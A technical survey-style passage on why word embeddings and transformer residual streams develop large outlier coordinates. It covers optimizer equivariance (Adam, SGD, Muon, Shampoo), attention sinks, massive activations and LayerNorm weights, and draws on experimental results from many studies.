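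The max norm, the size of a vector's largest coordinate, describes this behaviour geometrically. Among all steps of length η, the SGD direction lowers the loss fastest. Adam's first step lowers it fastest among all steps that change no coordinate by more than η. These steps form a square in two dimensions and a cube in three, and a rotation moves the corners of both. Xie, Mohamadi and Li argue in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-Geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2025) that this geometry is Adam's main advantage over SGD, because the losses of real networks are smoother when one measures steps by the max norm.

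After the first step, Adam's averages smooth out the pure sign rule. Orvieto and Gower (2025, *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*) trained language models with 160 million parameters to test how much of Adam's performance the sign accounts for. The best version of signum, which averages the gradients and then keeps only the sign of each average, closed 96% of the gap in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between SGD and Adam. Adam still needed only three quarters of the training budget to reach the same perplexity as signum. The sign rule is therefore a good but incomplete approximation to Adam.

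Adam and AdaGrad remain equivariant under reorderings and sign changes of the coordinates, because squaring the gradient removes its signs and every coordinate follows the same update rule. These optimizers can make the axes differ from diagonal directions, but if the starting distribution has the same symmetry, every axis is equally likely to become unusual. Outliers caused only by the optimizer should therefore appear at different coordinates in runs with different random seeds.

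### Checking word2vec and GloVe

Word2vec uses plain SGD. For a real pair with dot product x, one step is

v → v + η(1 − σ(x))u
u → u + η(1 − σ(x))v

For a random pair, the step's coefficient is −σ(x) instead of 1 − σ(x). Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the dot product x, so each step rotates with its vector. The program chooses random words by their frequency, which doesn't depend on the vectors. Word2vec therefore has both an invariant loss and an equivariant optimizer.

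The starting distribution in the original word2vec program is not quite rotation-invariant. The program sets the context vectors to zero, which no rotation changes, but it draws each coordinate of a word vector uniformly between −1/(2d) and 1/(2d). The word vectors therefore start in a cube aligned with the coordinate axes. With d = 300, the cube's corners are about 17 times as far from its centre as the middles of its faces.

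This asymmetry is small. The cube has the same variance in every direction, and only finer properties differ, such as the kurtosis across words, which is 1.8 along an axis and about 2.99 in a typical random direction. The axes therefore start with lighter tails than other directions, whereas explaining outliers would require heavier tails.

Early training should remove most of this difference. While the vectors are short, σ(x) is close to ½ for every pair, so each update to one vector in a pair is a nearly fixed multiple of the other. Coordinate k of each growing component is then a weighted sum of the starting values of coordinate k across the vocabulary, with the same weights for every k. If thousands of words contribute, this sum is nearly Gaussian, so the component points in an almost uniformly random direction.

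GloVe starts from a similar small cube and also has an invariant loss, but it uses AdaGrad, which keeps a separate sum of squared gradients for each coordinate of each word. The published program starts every sum at 1, so the first update to a word's vector is a plain gradient step. Later updates depend more on the axes as squared gradients accumulate, which happens sooner for frequent words. Using one sum per word, shared by all its coordinates, would remove this dependence, because a rotation does not change the sum of the gradient's squared coordinates. GloVe is therefore the more likely of the two to have unusual coordinates.

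### What plain gradient descent leaves free

Small gradient steps that start from short vectors keep the word and context vectors balanced, as the previous section showed for single coordinates. Let the rows of V be the word vectors and the rows of U the context vectors. Under gradient flow, which is the limit of very small steps, the matrix VᵀV − UᵀU never changes.

Word2vec starts with a small imbalance because only its word vectors are nonzero. With 100,000 words and 300 coordinates, the squares of each coordinate initially sum to about 0.09 over the vocabulary. If the trained word vectors had length 1, this sum would be about 333. The imbalance is therefore negligible by the end of training, provided the steps are small enough for the limit to be accurate.

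Balance leaves only rotations free. Suppose VᵀV = UᵀU = S, where S has an inverse, and apply an invertible map C to the word vectors and C⁻ᵀ to the context vectors. The new pair is balanced only if

CSCᵀ = C⁻ᵀSC⁻¹

Multiplying by Cᵀ on the left and C on the right, and writing P = CᵀC, gives PSP = S, so (S^½PS^½)² = S². A positive definite matrix has only one positive definite square root, so S^½PS^½ = S. Therefore P = I, which means C is a rotation.

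Adaptive step sizes weaken this restriction. In experiments on factored matrices, Singh measured a final imbalance of 0.06 for gradient descent and 5.37 for Adam. So GloVe's optimizer may affect the angles between word vectors as well as the orientation of the axes.

The data also determine a set of directions within the embedding. For short vectors, −log σ(x) is approximately log 2 − x/2 + x²/8. Inserting this into the skip-gram loss gives, for each pair of words, a constant plus

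(nᵢⱼ⁺ + nᵢⱼ⁻)/8 · (vᵢ · uⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²

where Mᵢⱼ = 2(nᵢⱼ⁺ − nᵢⱼ⁻)/(nᵢⱼ⁺ + nᵢⱼ⁻). The target Mᵢⱼ is positive when the words occur together more often than random pairing would produce, and negative when they do so less often. Training then amounts to approximating the table M by dot products.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) solved the gradient flow of this simplified loss exactly in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. The model learns the components of M one at a time, strongest first, until it has learned as many components as it has coordinates. When the model was trained on Wikipedia, its strongest components corresponded to recognisable topics, and it behaved similarly to word2vec.

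Each component is a pattern over words together with a direction in the embedding space. The corpus determines each pattern and its strength, and makes different components perpendicular. The starting values determine the orientation of the whole set of directions. The strongest component can therefore order the words the same way in two runs but lie along unrelated combinations of coordinates. A singular value decomposition can recover it from either run, but there is no reason to expect it to lie on a single axis.

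### Which optimizers are equivariant

Singh gives a general test for optimizers. Let G be the gradient matrix of one set of vectors, with a row for each word and a column for each coordinate. Rotating the vectors turns G into GQ. A rule Φ that uses only the current gradient is equivariant when Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q, and Singh, building on an earlier theorem about equivariant functions, shows that this is true exactly when

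Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

for some matrix-valued function H. The entries of GGᵀ are the dot products between the words' gradients. An equivariant rule can therefore mix gradients from different words, with weights that depend on these dot products, but it can't treat one coordinate differently from another.

One half of the proof is immediate, since (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ. For the other half, suppose Φ is equivariant. The reflection that fixes every row of G and reverses all directions perpendicular to those rows leaves G unchanged. It must therefore leave Φ(G) unchanged too, so each row of Φ(G) is a linear combination of rows of G. If two gradient matrices have the same GGᵀ, one is a rotation of the other, and by equivariance the same combinations give Φ for both.

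A fixed function applied to each entry of G separately passes this test only if it multiplies every entry by the same constant. The first steps of Adam, RMSProp (Adam without the averaged gradient) and signum apply a nonlinear function to each entry, so they fail the test. The update of Lion, another optimizer based on signs, fails for the same reason. Adafactor saves memory by combining row and column sums, and its column sums also depend on the axes.

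Several adaptive methods do pass. Scalar-Adam divides every entry by one shared number, based on the mean squared gradient. Muon takes the singular value decomposition of the averaged gradient and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. A rotation changes the singular vectors on one side but none of the singular values, so it simply rotates the result. Shampoo computes

(L + λI)^(−¼) G (R + λI)^(−¼)

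where L and R are running sums of GGᵀ and GᵀG, and λ is a damping constant. Rotation leaves L alone and turns R into QᵀRQ, so the update rotates with the gradient. Momentum, which averages past gradients, also preserves equivariance.

These classifications apply to individual update rules, but people do not always train a whole network with one rule. Orvieto and Gower point out that recent large-scale versions of Muon still use Adam for the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation parameters. A transformer trained this way does not satisfy the equivariance premise for its residual stream.

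### What the choice of optimizer changes

Singh compared nine optimizers on a problem with the same symmetry as word embeddings. The task was to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 (one whose entries are dot products of three-coordinate vectors) from 462 random weighted sums of its entries. A rank-3 matrix of this size has 231 free numbers, so the measurements were enough to identify it in principle. But the model was a product of two 40 × 40 matrices, so it could also fit the data with infinitely many matrices of higher rank. Every run started near zero and continued until the training loss was below 10⁻⁷.

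The recovery error below is the size of the difference between the solution and the hidden matrix, divided by the size of the hidden matrix. The effective rank measures how many components of the solution carry substantial weight. The values are averages over three random seeds.

| Optimizer | Equivariant | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
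| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | no | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | no | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 | 14.37 |

The two groups' errors did not overlap. The worst run of an equivariant method had an error of 0.313, and the best run of a coordinate-wise method had 0.337. Singh chose each method's step size by its recovery error, which requires knowing the answer. With the step size that fitted the data fastest, eight of the nine methods still fell on the predicted side. The exception was Muon, whose error rose to about 0.91.

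Gradient descent finds low-rank solutions because it grows each component at a rate proportional to its current size and fits the strong ones first. In a simplified model of two components with target strengths 1 and 0.5, both starting at 0.0001, the weaker has reached only about 0.03 when the stronger reaches 0.9. Adam gives weak coordinates relatively large steps, which makes this order less distinct.

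To isolate the cause, Singh built a family of optimizers between Adam and scalar-Adam by gradually replacing the separate denominators with a shared one. The error fell steadily, from 0.570 at the Adam end through 0.459, 0.348 and 0.260 to 0.201 at the scalar-Adam end. However, this change both removes the dependence on axes and makes the step size the same for every row. A version with one denominator per row, which is equivariant but still adapts to each row, had an error of 0.461, so restoring equivariance alone closed only about 30% of the gap.

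Other exceptions show that equivariance and good recovery are separate properties. Signum, a coordinate-wise method, recovered larger matrices almost perfectly in all ten seeds when the training run was longer and gradually slowed. Shampoo, which is equivariant, did worse than Adam at four of five larger sizes when its damping was fixed. Another equivariant method, which Singh designed as a test case, had an error of 0.61 on the original task. The nine-way split is therefore weak evidence that axis dependence causes poor recovery.

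A more direct experiment held the problem and the starting product fixed and changed only the axes. Across twelve problems with four random rotations each, rotation changed Adam's fitted matrix by an average of 33% of its size. Reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs moved the starting values just as far, but changed the fitted matrix only by rounding error. With gradient descent and scalar-Adam, the fitted matrix stayed the same in all cases. Adam's average recovery error hardly changed, from 0.544 without rotation to 0.537 with it. Adam's solution depended on the axes, but no set of axes was systematically better, as expected when the starting values come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction.

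Singh found a similar pattern in real data when filling in missing entries in four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel. As the step size shrank, scalar-Adam's fitted matrix approached that of gradient descent, but Adam's did not. At a step size of 10⁻⁶, Adam's matrix was at least 293 times as far from gradient descent's as scalar-Adam's was. The better method for predicting the missing entries varied from image to image.

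Attention heads have the same symmetry. A head scores pairs of positions using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and rotating both matrices together leaves every score unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair initially computed the same function and saw the same data, but one had rotated query and key matrices. With Adam, their outputs diverged at the first step, and the gap was about ten thousand times as large as the one caused by a tiny random disturbance. By the end, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the pairs still matched to within rounding error.

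The separated models had nearly the same accuracy. On a text task, averaging the weights of two such models, after undoing the rotation as far as possible, raised the loss by 0.052 nats (a unit of prediction error), compared with 1.72 for two models from unrelated starts. Averaging rotated copies of GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning did not raise the loss. Adam therefore depends on the axes inside a transformer too, but this had little effect on performance in these tests. Singh's results come from a single-author preprint and mostly small models, though the first-step differences follow from the algebra at any size.

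### Rotating every parameter at once

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, tested whether Adam benefits from the axes in which people normally write a network's parameters. They computed each gradient, rotated it, let Adam calculate a step from the rotated gradient, and rotated the step back. The network and its starting weights stayed the same, so any change in performance came from the axes in which Adam worked. A full rotation matrix for millions of parameters is too large to store, so they combined rotations of smaller blocks of parameters with reorderings of the parameters.

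Random rotations across the whole parameter space slowed training by 16% for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and by 96% for a small vision transformer. ResNet-50, an image network without attention, slowed very little. Rotating within each layer slowed training less than rotating across layers. Rotating only among the weights that lead into the same output neuron did not slow training significantly, and it slightly helped GPT-2.

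These rotations are much broader than the ones that leave a word embedding's loss unchanged. A rotation of all the parameters can mix a coordinate of "cat" with a coordinate of "dog", or an embedding weight with an attention weight. It changes the optimizer's axes, but the network has no corresponding symmetry. A rotation of the shared space instead applies one d × d matrix to every word's vector, or to every place where a transformer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The 16% slowdown therefore does not measure how much Adam relies on the residual stream's coordinates.

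The narrower rotations are more informative. In a matrix that reads from the stream, rotating the stream mixes the weights leading into each output neuron, which did not slow training. In a matrix that writes to the stream, each output neuron is a stream coordinate, so the rotation mixes weights that leave the same input neuron. Maes and colleagues found that this mixing did slow training. If the stream's axes matter to Adam, the matrices that write to it are therefore the more likely reason. The comparison is indirect, because the experiment rotated each group of weights independently instead of using one shared rotation.

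The usual axes are not the best ones for Adam either. GPT-2 trained faster in rotated coordinates than in its ordinary ones when Maes and colleagues chose the rotations from the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient and updated them every 200 steps.

### From axis dependence to large coordinates

These experiments all show that Adam's result depends on the axes, but none shows that large signals concentrate on single axes. Singh compared fitted matrices and attention products, and Maes and colleagues compared training speed. Neither comparison shows whether one coordinate is much larger than the others.

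The simplest model of Adam, the sign rule, predicts entries of similar size rather than outliers. Suppose a word vector and a context vector are both (0.10, 0.01), and training needs to raise their dot product. Each vector's gradient is proportional to the other vector, so gradient descent multiplies both coordinates by the same factor. When the first reaches 1.00, the second is 0.10. The sign rule instead adds equal amounts to both, giving (1.00, 0.91), which turns a vector that began near an axis towards a diagonal. Over many coordinates, it tends to produce vectors whose entries have similar sizes, with a kurtosis near 1, whereas outlier coordinates raise the kurtosis far above 3.

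Random noise in the gradients does not reverse this result. Suppose the average gradient has length 1 and each coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation s. Adam's average speed along the gradient's average direction is about 1/√(1 + s²) if that direction is an axis, and 1/√(1/d + s²) if it is spread evenly over d coordinates. For s = 1 and d = 1,000, the speed is 0.71 along the axis and almost exactly 1 along the spread direction. When the noise has the same standard deviation in every coordinate, Adam is never faster along an axis.

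Something else must therefore explain any alignment, and one candidate is the max-norm geometry. It is well supported as a description of Adam's steps. Other work extends it to AdamW, the common version of Adam that also shrinks the weights, by showing that AdamW in effect limits the largest weight. This limit discourages large individual weights, so it does not directly explain an outlier. An outlier can still arise in the residual stream, where each coordinate is a sum over many weights. If 3,000 weights of 0.02 all multiply inputs of 1, the coordinate receives 60. But every other coordinate could also receive 60 under the same limit, so the geometry does not explain why only a few become large.

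A more promising candidate is how Adam adapts to gradients of different sizes. Suppose there are 1,000 coordinates, and gradients along one direction are 100 times as large as along any other. If that direction is an axis, only one coordinate has a large denominator, and Adam can take small steps there without slowing down anywhere else. If the direction is spread evenly across the coordinates, it contributes a component of about 100/√1,000, or 3.2, to each coordinate's gradient. Every denominator then grows by a factor of about √(1 + 10), or 3.3, which slows Adam along all the other directions too.

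The measurements of Maes and colleagues are consistent with this account. After they randomly rotated all the parameters, Adam's averages of squared gradients became more alike across parameters, so Adam adapted less and training slowed. However, they could not explain the benefit of the rotations based on singular values in the same way. Even if alignment makes training faster, an optimizer follows the gradient of the loss and does not search for axes in which it would train faster. Small accidental alignments would have to grow during training to produce outliers, and neither Maes and colleagues nor Singh tested for that.

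A third proposal concerns the Hessian, the matrix that describes how changing one parameter affects the gradient of another. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Hessian approaches a block-diagonal form during training, in which parameters mainly affect others in the same group, and that the groups differ strongly from one another. Zhang proves that this structure makes Adam's separate scaling effective. The structure could also explain why mixing weights within one output neuron is harmless while broader mixing is not. In the matrices that write to the residual stream, each coordinate would then have its own group of weights, and the stream's axes would matter.

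The evidence for this third account is mixed. Maes and colleagues also found the largest Hessian entries within the same neuron or layer. But they calculated that the many small entries outside those groups contributed more to changes in the gradient than the large ones inside. They also tested two simpler descriptions of how Adam depends on the axes. The first, a bound on the largest gradient entry, failed. Randomly rotating all the parameters reduced that entry from 0.883 to 0.015, which should have helped Adam, but training slowed. The second, smoothness in the max norm, which Xie and colleagues emphasise, did better but did not fully match Adam's behaviour.

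All three accounts explain why Adam might work better in some axes than in others, but none derives a few very large coordinates from the update rule or explains where a large signal would come from. The network might need such a signal for reasons unrelated to the optimizer, and Adam could still determine whether it lies on one coordinate or spreads over many. Separating these possibilities requires training the same network with different optimizers and measuring both the total size of the signal and its kurtosis in the original coordinates.

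## The view that transformers need a few very large coordinates

Several research groups think that transformers need very large coordinate values because of attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. They have measured which coordinates are large and at which tokens, and have removed the large values to see what stops working.

### Splitting cosine similarity by coordinate

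In many transformers, the vectors of two unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this to individual coordinates by writing the similarity as a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in every layer of four language models, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. The averages add up to the expected similarity of two random tokens, which is the usual measure of anisotropy. If every coordinate contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the total. The table gives the layer with the highest expected similarity in each model.

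| Model | Layer | Expected similarity | Largest share | Second share | Third share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In XLNet's final layer, coordinate 667 has a mean of 180.0, while the other coordinates have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. In a vector with these typical values, coordinate 667 contributes 32,400 to the squared length, and the other 767 together contribute about 460. Two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 even if their other coordinates are unrelated. No single coordinate dominates in word2vec or GloVe.

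The large coordinates also vary a great deal. A large but constant coordinate would raise every similarity by about the same amount, so removing it would not change which pairs look most alike. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate and recomputed the similarities of the same pairs, the new values explained only 4.6% of the variance of the old ones in BERT's layer 11, and 2.8% in XLNet's final layer. Much of the variation in these coordinates depends on whether a token is a full stop or the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the mean similarity between the vectors of two first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 and 0.564 for tokens elsewhere.

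The smaller coordinates still hold useful information. When Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cosine similarity agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT.

A rotation changes the shares but not the expected similarity. After a random rotation, XLNet's expected similarity would still be 0.981, and the largest share would typically be between 1% and 2%.

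Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of coordinate in larger language models when they tried to run them with 8-bit numbers. *LLM.int8()* reports values in these coordinates up to 20 times larger than the rest. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters, these outliers affected every layer and 75% of tokens. A single input contained about 150,000 of them, all in the same six coordinates. Setting those coordinates to zero worsened perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates worsened it by about 0.1%. To run the models in mostly 8-bit numbers, Dettmers and colleagues kept only the outlier coordinates in 16 bits.

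### LayerNorm weights, position and word frequency

Each layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm that has a learned gain and bias for every coordinate. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. The standard version of BERT had two, coordinates 308 and 381. Setting their gains and biases to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but it raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random pairs of coordinates gave a loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, zeroing the coordinates that met the same criterion raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

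Large weights alone do not explain the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues instead removed BERT's 24 largest gains, wherever they were, along with the matching biases, the loss rose only to 2.74. Removing the 24 largest biases and their matching gains raised it to 3.42. Removing the same coordinate in every layer raised the loss the most.

The network can also learn to work without these coordinates. Removing both of them after BERT had been fine-tuned for a language task lowered its score by 8.6 to 44.1 points, depending on the task. Removing them before fine-tuning lowered it by 0.7 to 2.9 points.

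Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, traced the outliers to position embeddings, which are vectors added to the input to mark each token's place. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the largest in nearly all position embeddings and also in the vectors that the later layers produce. They then trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position embeddings. Coordinate 81 was the largest in 82.56% of vectors in the model with position embeddings, while no outlier appeared in the model without them. But the model without them has no information about word order, and its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary version, so it might lack outliers because it is a poor model.

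Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that the values at BERT's two outlier coordinates correlate with how often a token occurs in the training text. To test for a causal link, they trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. They scored each model on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, before and after removing the coordinate whose loss damaged it most.

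| Training text | Full model | Most damaging coordinate removed |
|---|---|---|
| A separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Many common words replaced with rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The outlier effect almost disappeared in the model trained on text where common words appeared less often. Puccetti and colleagues caution that this model was also worse overall, which could account for part of the difference. The experiment also shows that the training data help determine which coordinate becomes large. It was coordinate 378 in the first two models and 362 in the third, although all three started from the same weights.

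Removing coordinate 381 does the most harm in BERT's middle layers, while removing coordinate 308 does the most harm in the layers near the end. Puccetti and colleagues take this difference as a sign that two mechanisms may play a role: the position embeddings that Luo and colleagues identified and the LayerNorm weights that Kovaleva and colleagues studied.

The large values occur mostly at first tokens, separators and punctuation. We can describe these locations by position and frequency, but that doesn't explain how a large value at a full stop would be useful.

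### How a head can add almost nothing

An attention head gives every token it can see a score s, converts the scores into weights p, and adds the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors v to the residual stream. The conversion is called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)
output = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

An attention head's weights are always positive and sum to 1, so the head cannot give every token a weight of zero, even when it has no useful information to contribute. A head that links pronouns to names, for example, contributes nothing useful at most other words.

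Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, argue that models learn to work around this by putting the attention weight on a token with a tiny value vector, which researchers call an attention sink. In BERT, more than 97% of the outliers occurred at separators, full stops and commas. In the head the paper examines, nearly all the weight often went to these tokens, and their value vectors were small.

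Suppose, to see why this requires a huge number, that a token has 1,000 coordinates, with coordinate 17 equal to 1,000 and the others equal to plus or minus 1. The head can attend to 99 ordinary tokens, whose coordinates are all plus or minus 1.

1. The layer first normalises the vector. Its root mean square is √(1,000,999/1,000), or about 31.6, so coordinate 17 becomes 31.6 and the others shrink to about 0.03. Normalisation leaves the ordinary tokens unchanged.
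2. The key matrix turns the normalised vector into a key, which the head compares with each token's query to get a score. The key is now about 31.6 times the matrix column for coordinate 17, almost regardless of what the token is. If most queries point partly along that column, the token gets a high score from nearly everywhere.
3. Softmax exaggerates the difference. If the token's score is 10 above all the others, the 99 ordinary tokens share a weight of only 0.0045. With a lead of 2, they would still get 93%.
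4. The value matrix turns the normalised vector into a value vector. If its column for coordinate 17 is close to zero, only the other 999 coordinates contribute, and normalisation has shrunk them to about 3% of their usual size. The head therefore adds almost nothing.

A moderately large value would not be enough. If coordinate 17 were 10, normalisation would leave the other coordinates at about 0.95, and the token's own content would enter the value vector at nearly full strength.

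Bondarenko and colleagues add that softmax weights never reach exactly zero, so the gradient keeps pushing the outliers to grow. They tested this by stretching the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clipping them back to it. When this turned weights below about 0.03 into exact zeros, the largest activation in BERT fell from 735 to 20 and the average kurtosis fell from 3,076 to 80. Perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. With a threshold one tenth as high, the largest activation was still 688, and it was 741 when the clipping allowed exact ones but no exact zeros. This is good evidence that the lack of exact zeros causes the growth.

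The result also shows that the signal shrank, rather than only spreading across more coordinates. A vector with 768 coordinates, none above 20 in magnitude, has a length of at most 20·√768, or about 554. A vector with one coordinate of 735 has a length of at least 735, and rotating the axes doesn't change that length.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found more extreme values in newer models. They call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has at most four for a given input. They lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Sun and colleagues suggest that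 the first token is a convenient place for them because every later token can attend to it, and that punctuation carries little meaning that could be lost.

Sun and colleagues propose that heads attending to the tokens with massive activations add a nearly constant vector, which works like a bias term and need not be close to zero. To test this, they gave every head in a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value to attend to. The modified model performed as well as the ordinary one and developed no massive activations. Adding an extra token at the start of the input, without changing the heads, did not remove the massive activations. They lacked the resources to repeat the experiment on a larger model.

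The sink mechanism explains values that are large at a few tokens. It does not explain a coordinate that is equally large at every token, because that coordinate adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which does not change the softmax output. Outliers that are large at most tokens therefore need another explanation. Sun and colleagues confirmed that the two kinds of outlier are separate in practice. By Dettmers and colleagues' definition, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier coordinates and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them holds a massive activation.

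### Why studies disagree about importance

Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that the coordinates that dominate similarity do not dominate the model's behaviour. The mismatch was extreme in XLNet and GPT-2 and mildest in BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues found severe damage, including in XLNet, though the two studies' experiments differed in several ways.

| Study | Values set to zero | Where | Effect |
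|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Two XLNet coordinates | All layers at once | Loss rose from 5.2 to 8.4 |
| Timkey and van Schijndel | One coordinate at a time | One of the last four layers | XLNet's predictions barely changed |
| Luo and colleagues | BERT's outlier coordinate | Vectors taken out of the model | Sentiment classifier fell from 85.9% to 85.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | Four LLaMA2-7B activations | Layer 2 only | Perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity |

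The choice of measure probably does not explain the conflict. Timkey and van Schijndel used KL divergence, which compares the model's predicted probabilities before and after the change. It is above zero whenever those probabilities differ, even if the loss stays the same.

Depth is a better explanation. If large values mainly steer attention in later layers, removing them near the end should do little, because few attention heads remain to be affected. Kovaleva and colleagues found that switching off the outliers in BERT's last layer alone did not disrupt the model. Switching them off in the last two layers raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.67, and switching them off in all twelve raised it to 4.53. In the LLaMA2-7B experiment, removing the large values in a single early layer was enough to disrupt the model.

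The two studies' results conflict less for GPT-2. Removing one coordinate throughout the model raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, although removing six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300. The studies also selected coordinates by different rules, so they may have removed different ones.

Setting a value to zero is also a poor test of how much information it carries. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages over many texts, the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B stayed at 5.47 and its average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 68.94%. The network depends on these values being present, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

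### Size survives rotation, concentration does not

A rotation preserves the length of a vector, so it also preserves any effect that depends only on that length. The two massive values at LLaMA2-7B's first token give its vector a length of about 3,000. A random rotation would spread that length over the model's 4,096 coordinates. A typical coordinate would be about 46 and the largest about 170, less than six times the median. The token would no longer have massive activations by the definition above.

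The four steps above still produce a sink if we replace coordinate 17 with any direction r of length 1. The normalised vector is then about 31.6r, its key is 31.6 times W_K r, where W_K is the key matrix, and its value vector is small as long as the value matrix maps r close to zero. The argument doesn't require r to be an axis, and *QuaRot* relies on the same fact when it rotates trained models without changing their output.

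A need for attention sinks can therefore explain why some vectors are very long, but not why nearly all of that length lies on one or two coordinates. Which coordinates these are changes between runs, but this does not identify the cause of the concentration, because any cause that treats all the axes alike would produce the same variation.

The architecture of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet may explain their large coordinates. These models apply LayerNorm to the residual stream, so its gains and biases change the vector passed to the next layer. Part of that vector bypasses the next layer's matrices, so those matrices can't absorb the gains. A rotated version of the model would need a full matrix in place of each list of gains, which LayerNorm does not provide. The architecture therefore privileges the models' axes, and a single bias can make one coordinate large at every token. This fits what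 Kovaleva and colleagues and Luo and colleagues found in the LayerNorm weights.

Something similar may apply to Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes activations in that model too large for float16, a common 16-bit format with a maximum of 65,504, and links them to a normalisation step at the output of its layers. The gains in that step also act directly on what enters the residual stream.

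This explanation does not fit GPT-2 and LLaMA2, because they normalise only the copy of the residual stream that each layer takes as input. In these models, the next matrix can absorb the gains. Elhage and colleagues also still found outliers when all coordinates shared one gain.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input coordinate of one MLP layer controls whether a token develops massive activations. Many current models multiply two linear functions of the input inside such a layer, so when one input coordinate dominates, the output can grow with that coordinate's square. Mao and colleagues show that the output then approaches a mixture of a few columns of the layer's output matrix, and that those columns already have their largest entries at the outlier coordinates. This explains why a trained model always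 uses the same coordinates. It doesn't explain why training produced columns so close to the axes, and the controlling input is itself another signal on a single coordinate.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the abrupt appearance of massive activations to one layer, and reports that their direction stays stable after that layer. A stable direction remains stable when the axes are rotated, so this finding concerns the signal's size and persistence.

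*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that, in the Llama and Qwen model families, normalisation turns tokens with a few very large coordinates into sparse, nearly constant vectors, which makes attention sinks possible. The sinks depend on the vectors being nearly constant. A rotation would preserve this property but not the sparsity, which depends on the signal already lying on a few coordinates.

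According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. This is consistent with these activations helping to create sinks.

Researchers disagree about what sinks and large values are for. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) lists several proposals. Sinks might keep the vectors of different tokens from blending together in deep networks, or they might follow from the rule that attention weights sum to 1. One group has proved that sinks are necessary for certain computations that should run only after a trigger appears. Massive activations might also regulate gradients during training. These proposals explain why a network would have a sink or a long vector, but a rotated network could serve the same purposes.

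The gradient proposal may weaken the link between size and attention. Normalisation divides gradients by the root mean square of the vector, so a very long vector receives only weak gradients. In an experiment described in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), reducing the gradients that flow through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but not attention sinks. If that result holds generally, a network can have sinks without massive activations, and the extreme size of these activations may come from how training handles gradients.

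The same paper attributes the growth of massive activations to weight decay, which shrinks all weights by the same proportion at each step. Weight decay and the root mean square do not depend on the choice of axes, so neither can favour a single coordinate. The paper treats whether a privileged basis exists as a separate question.

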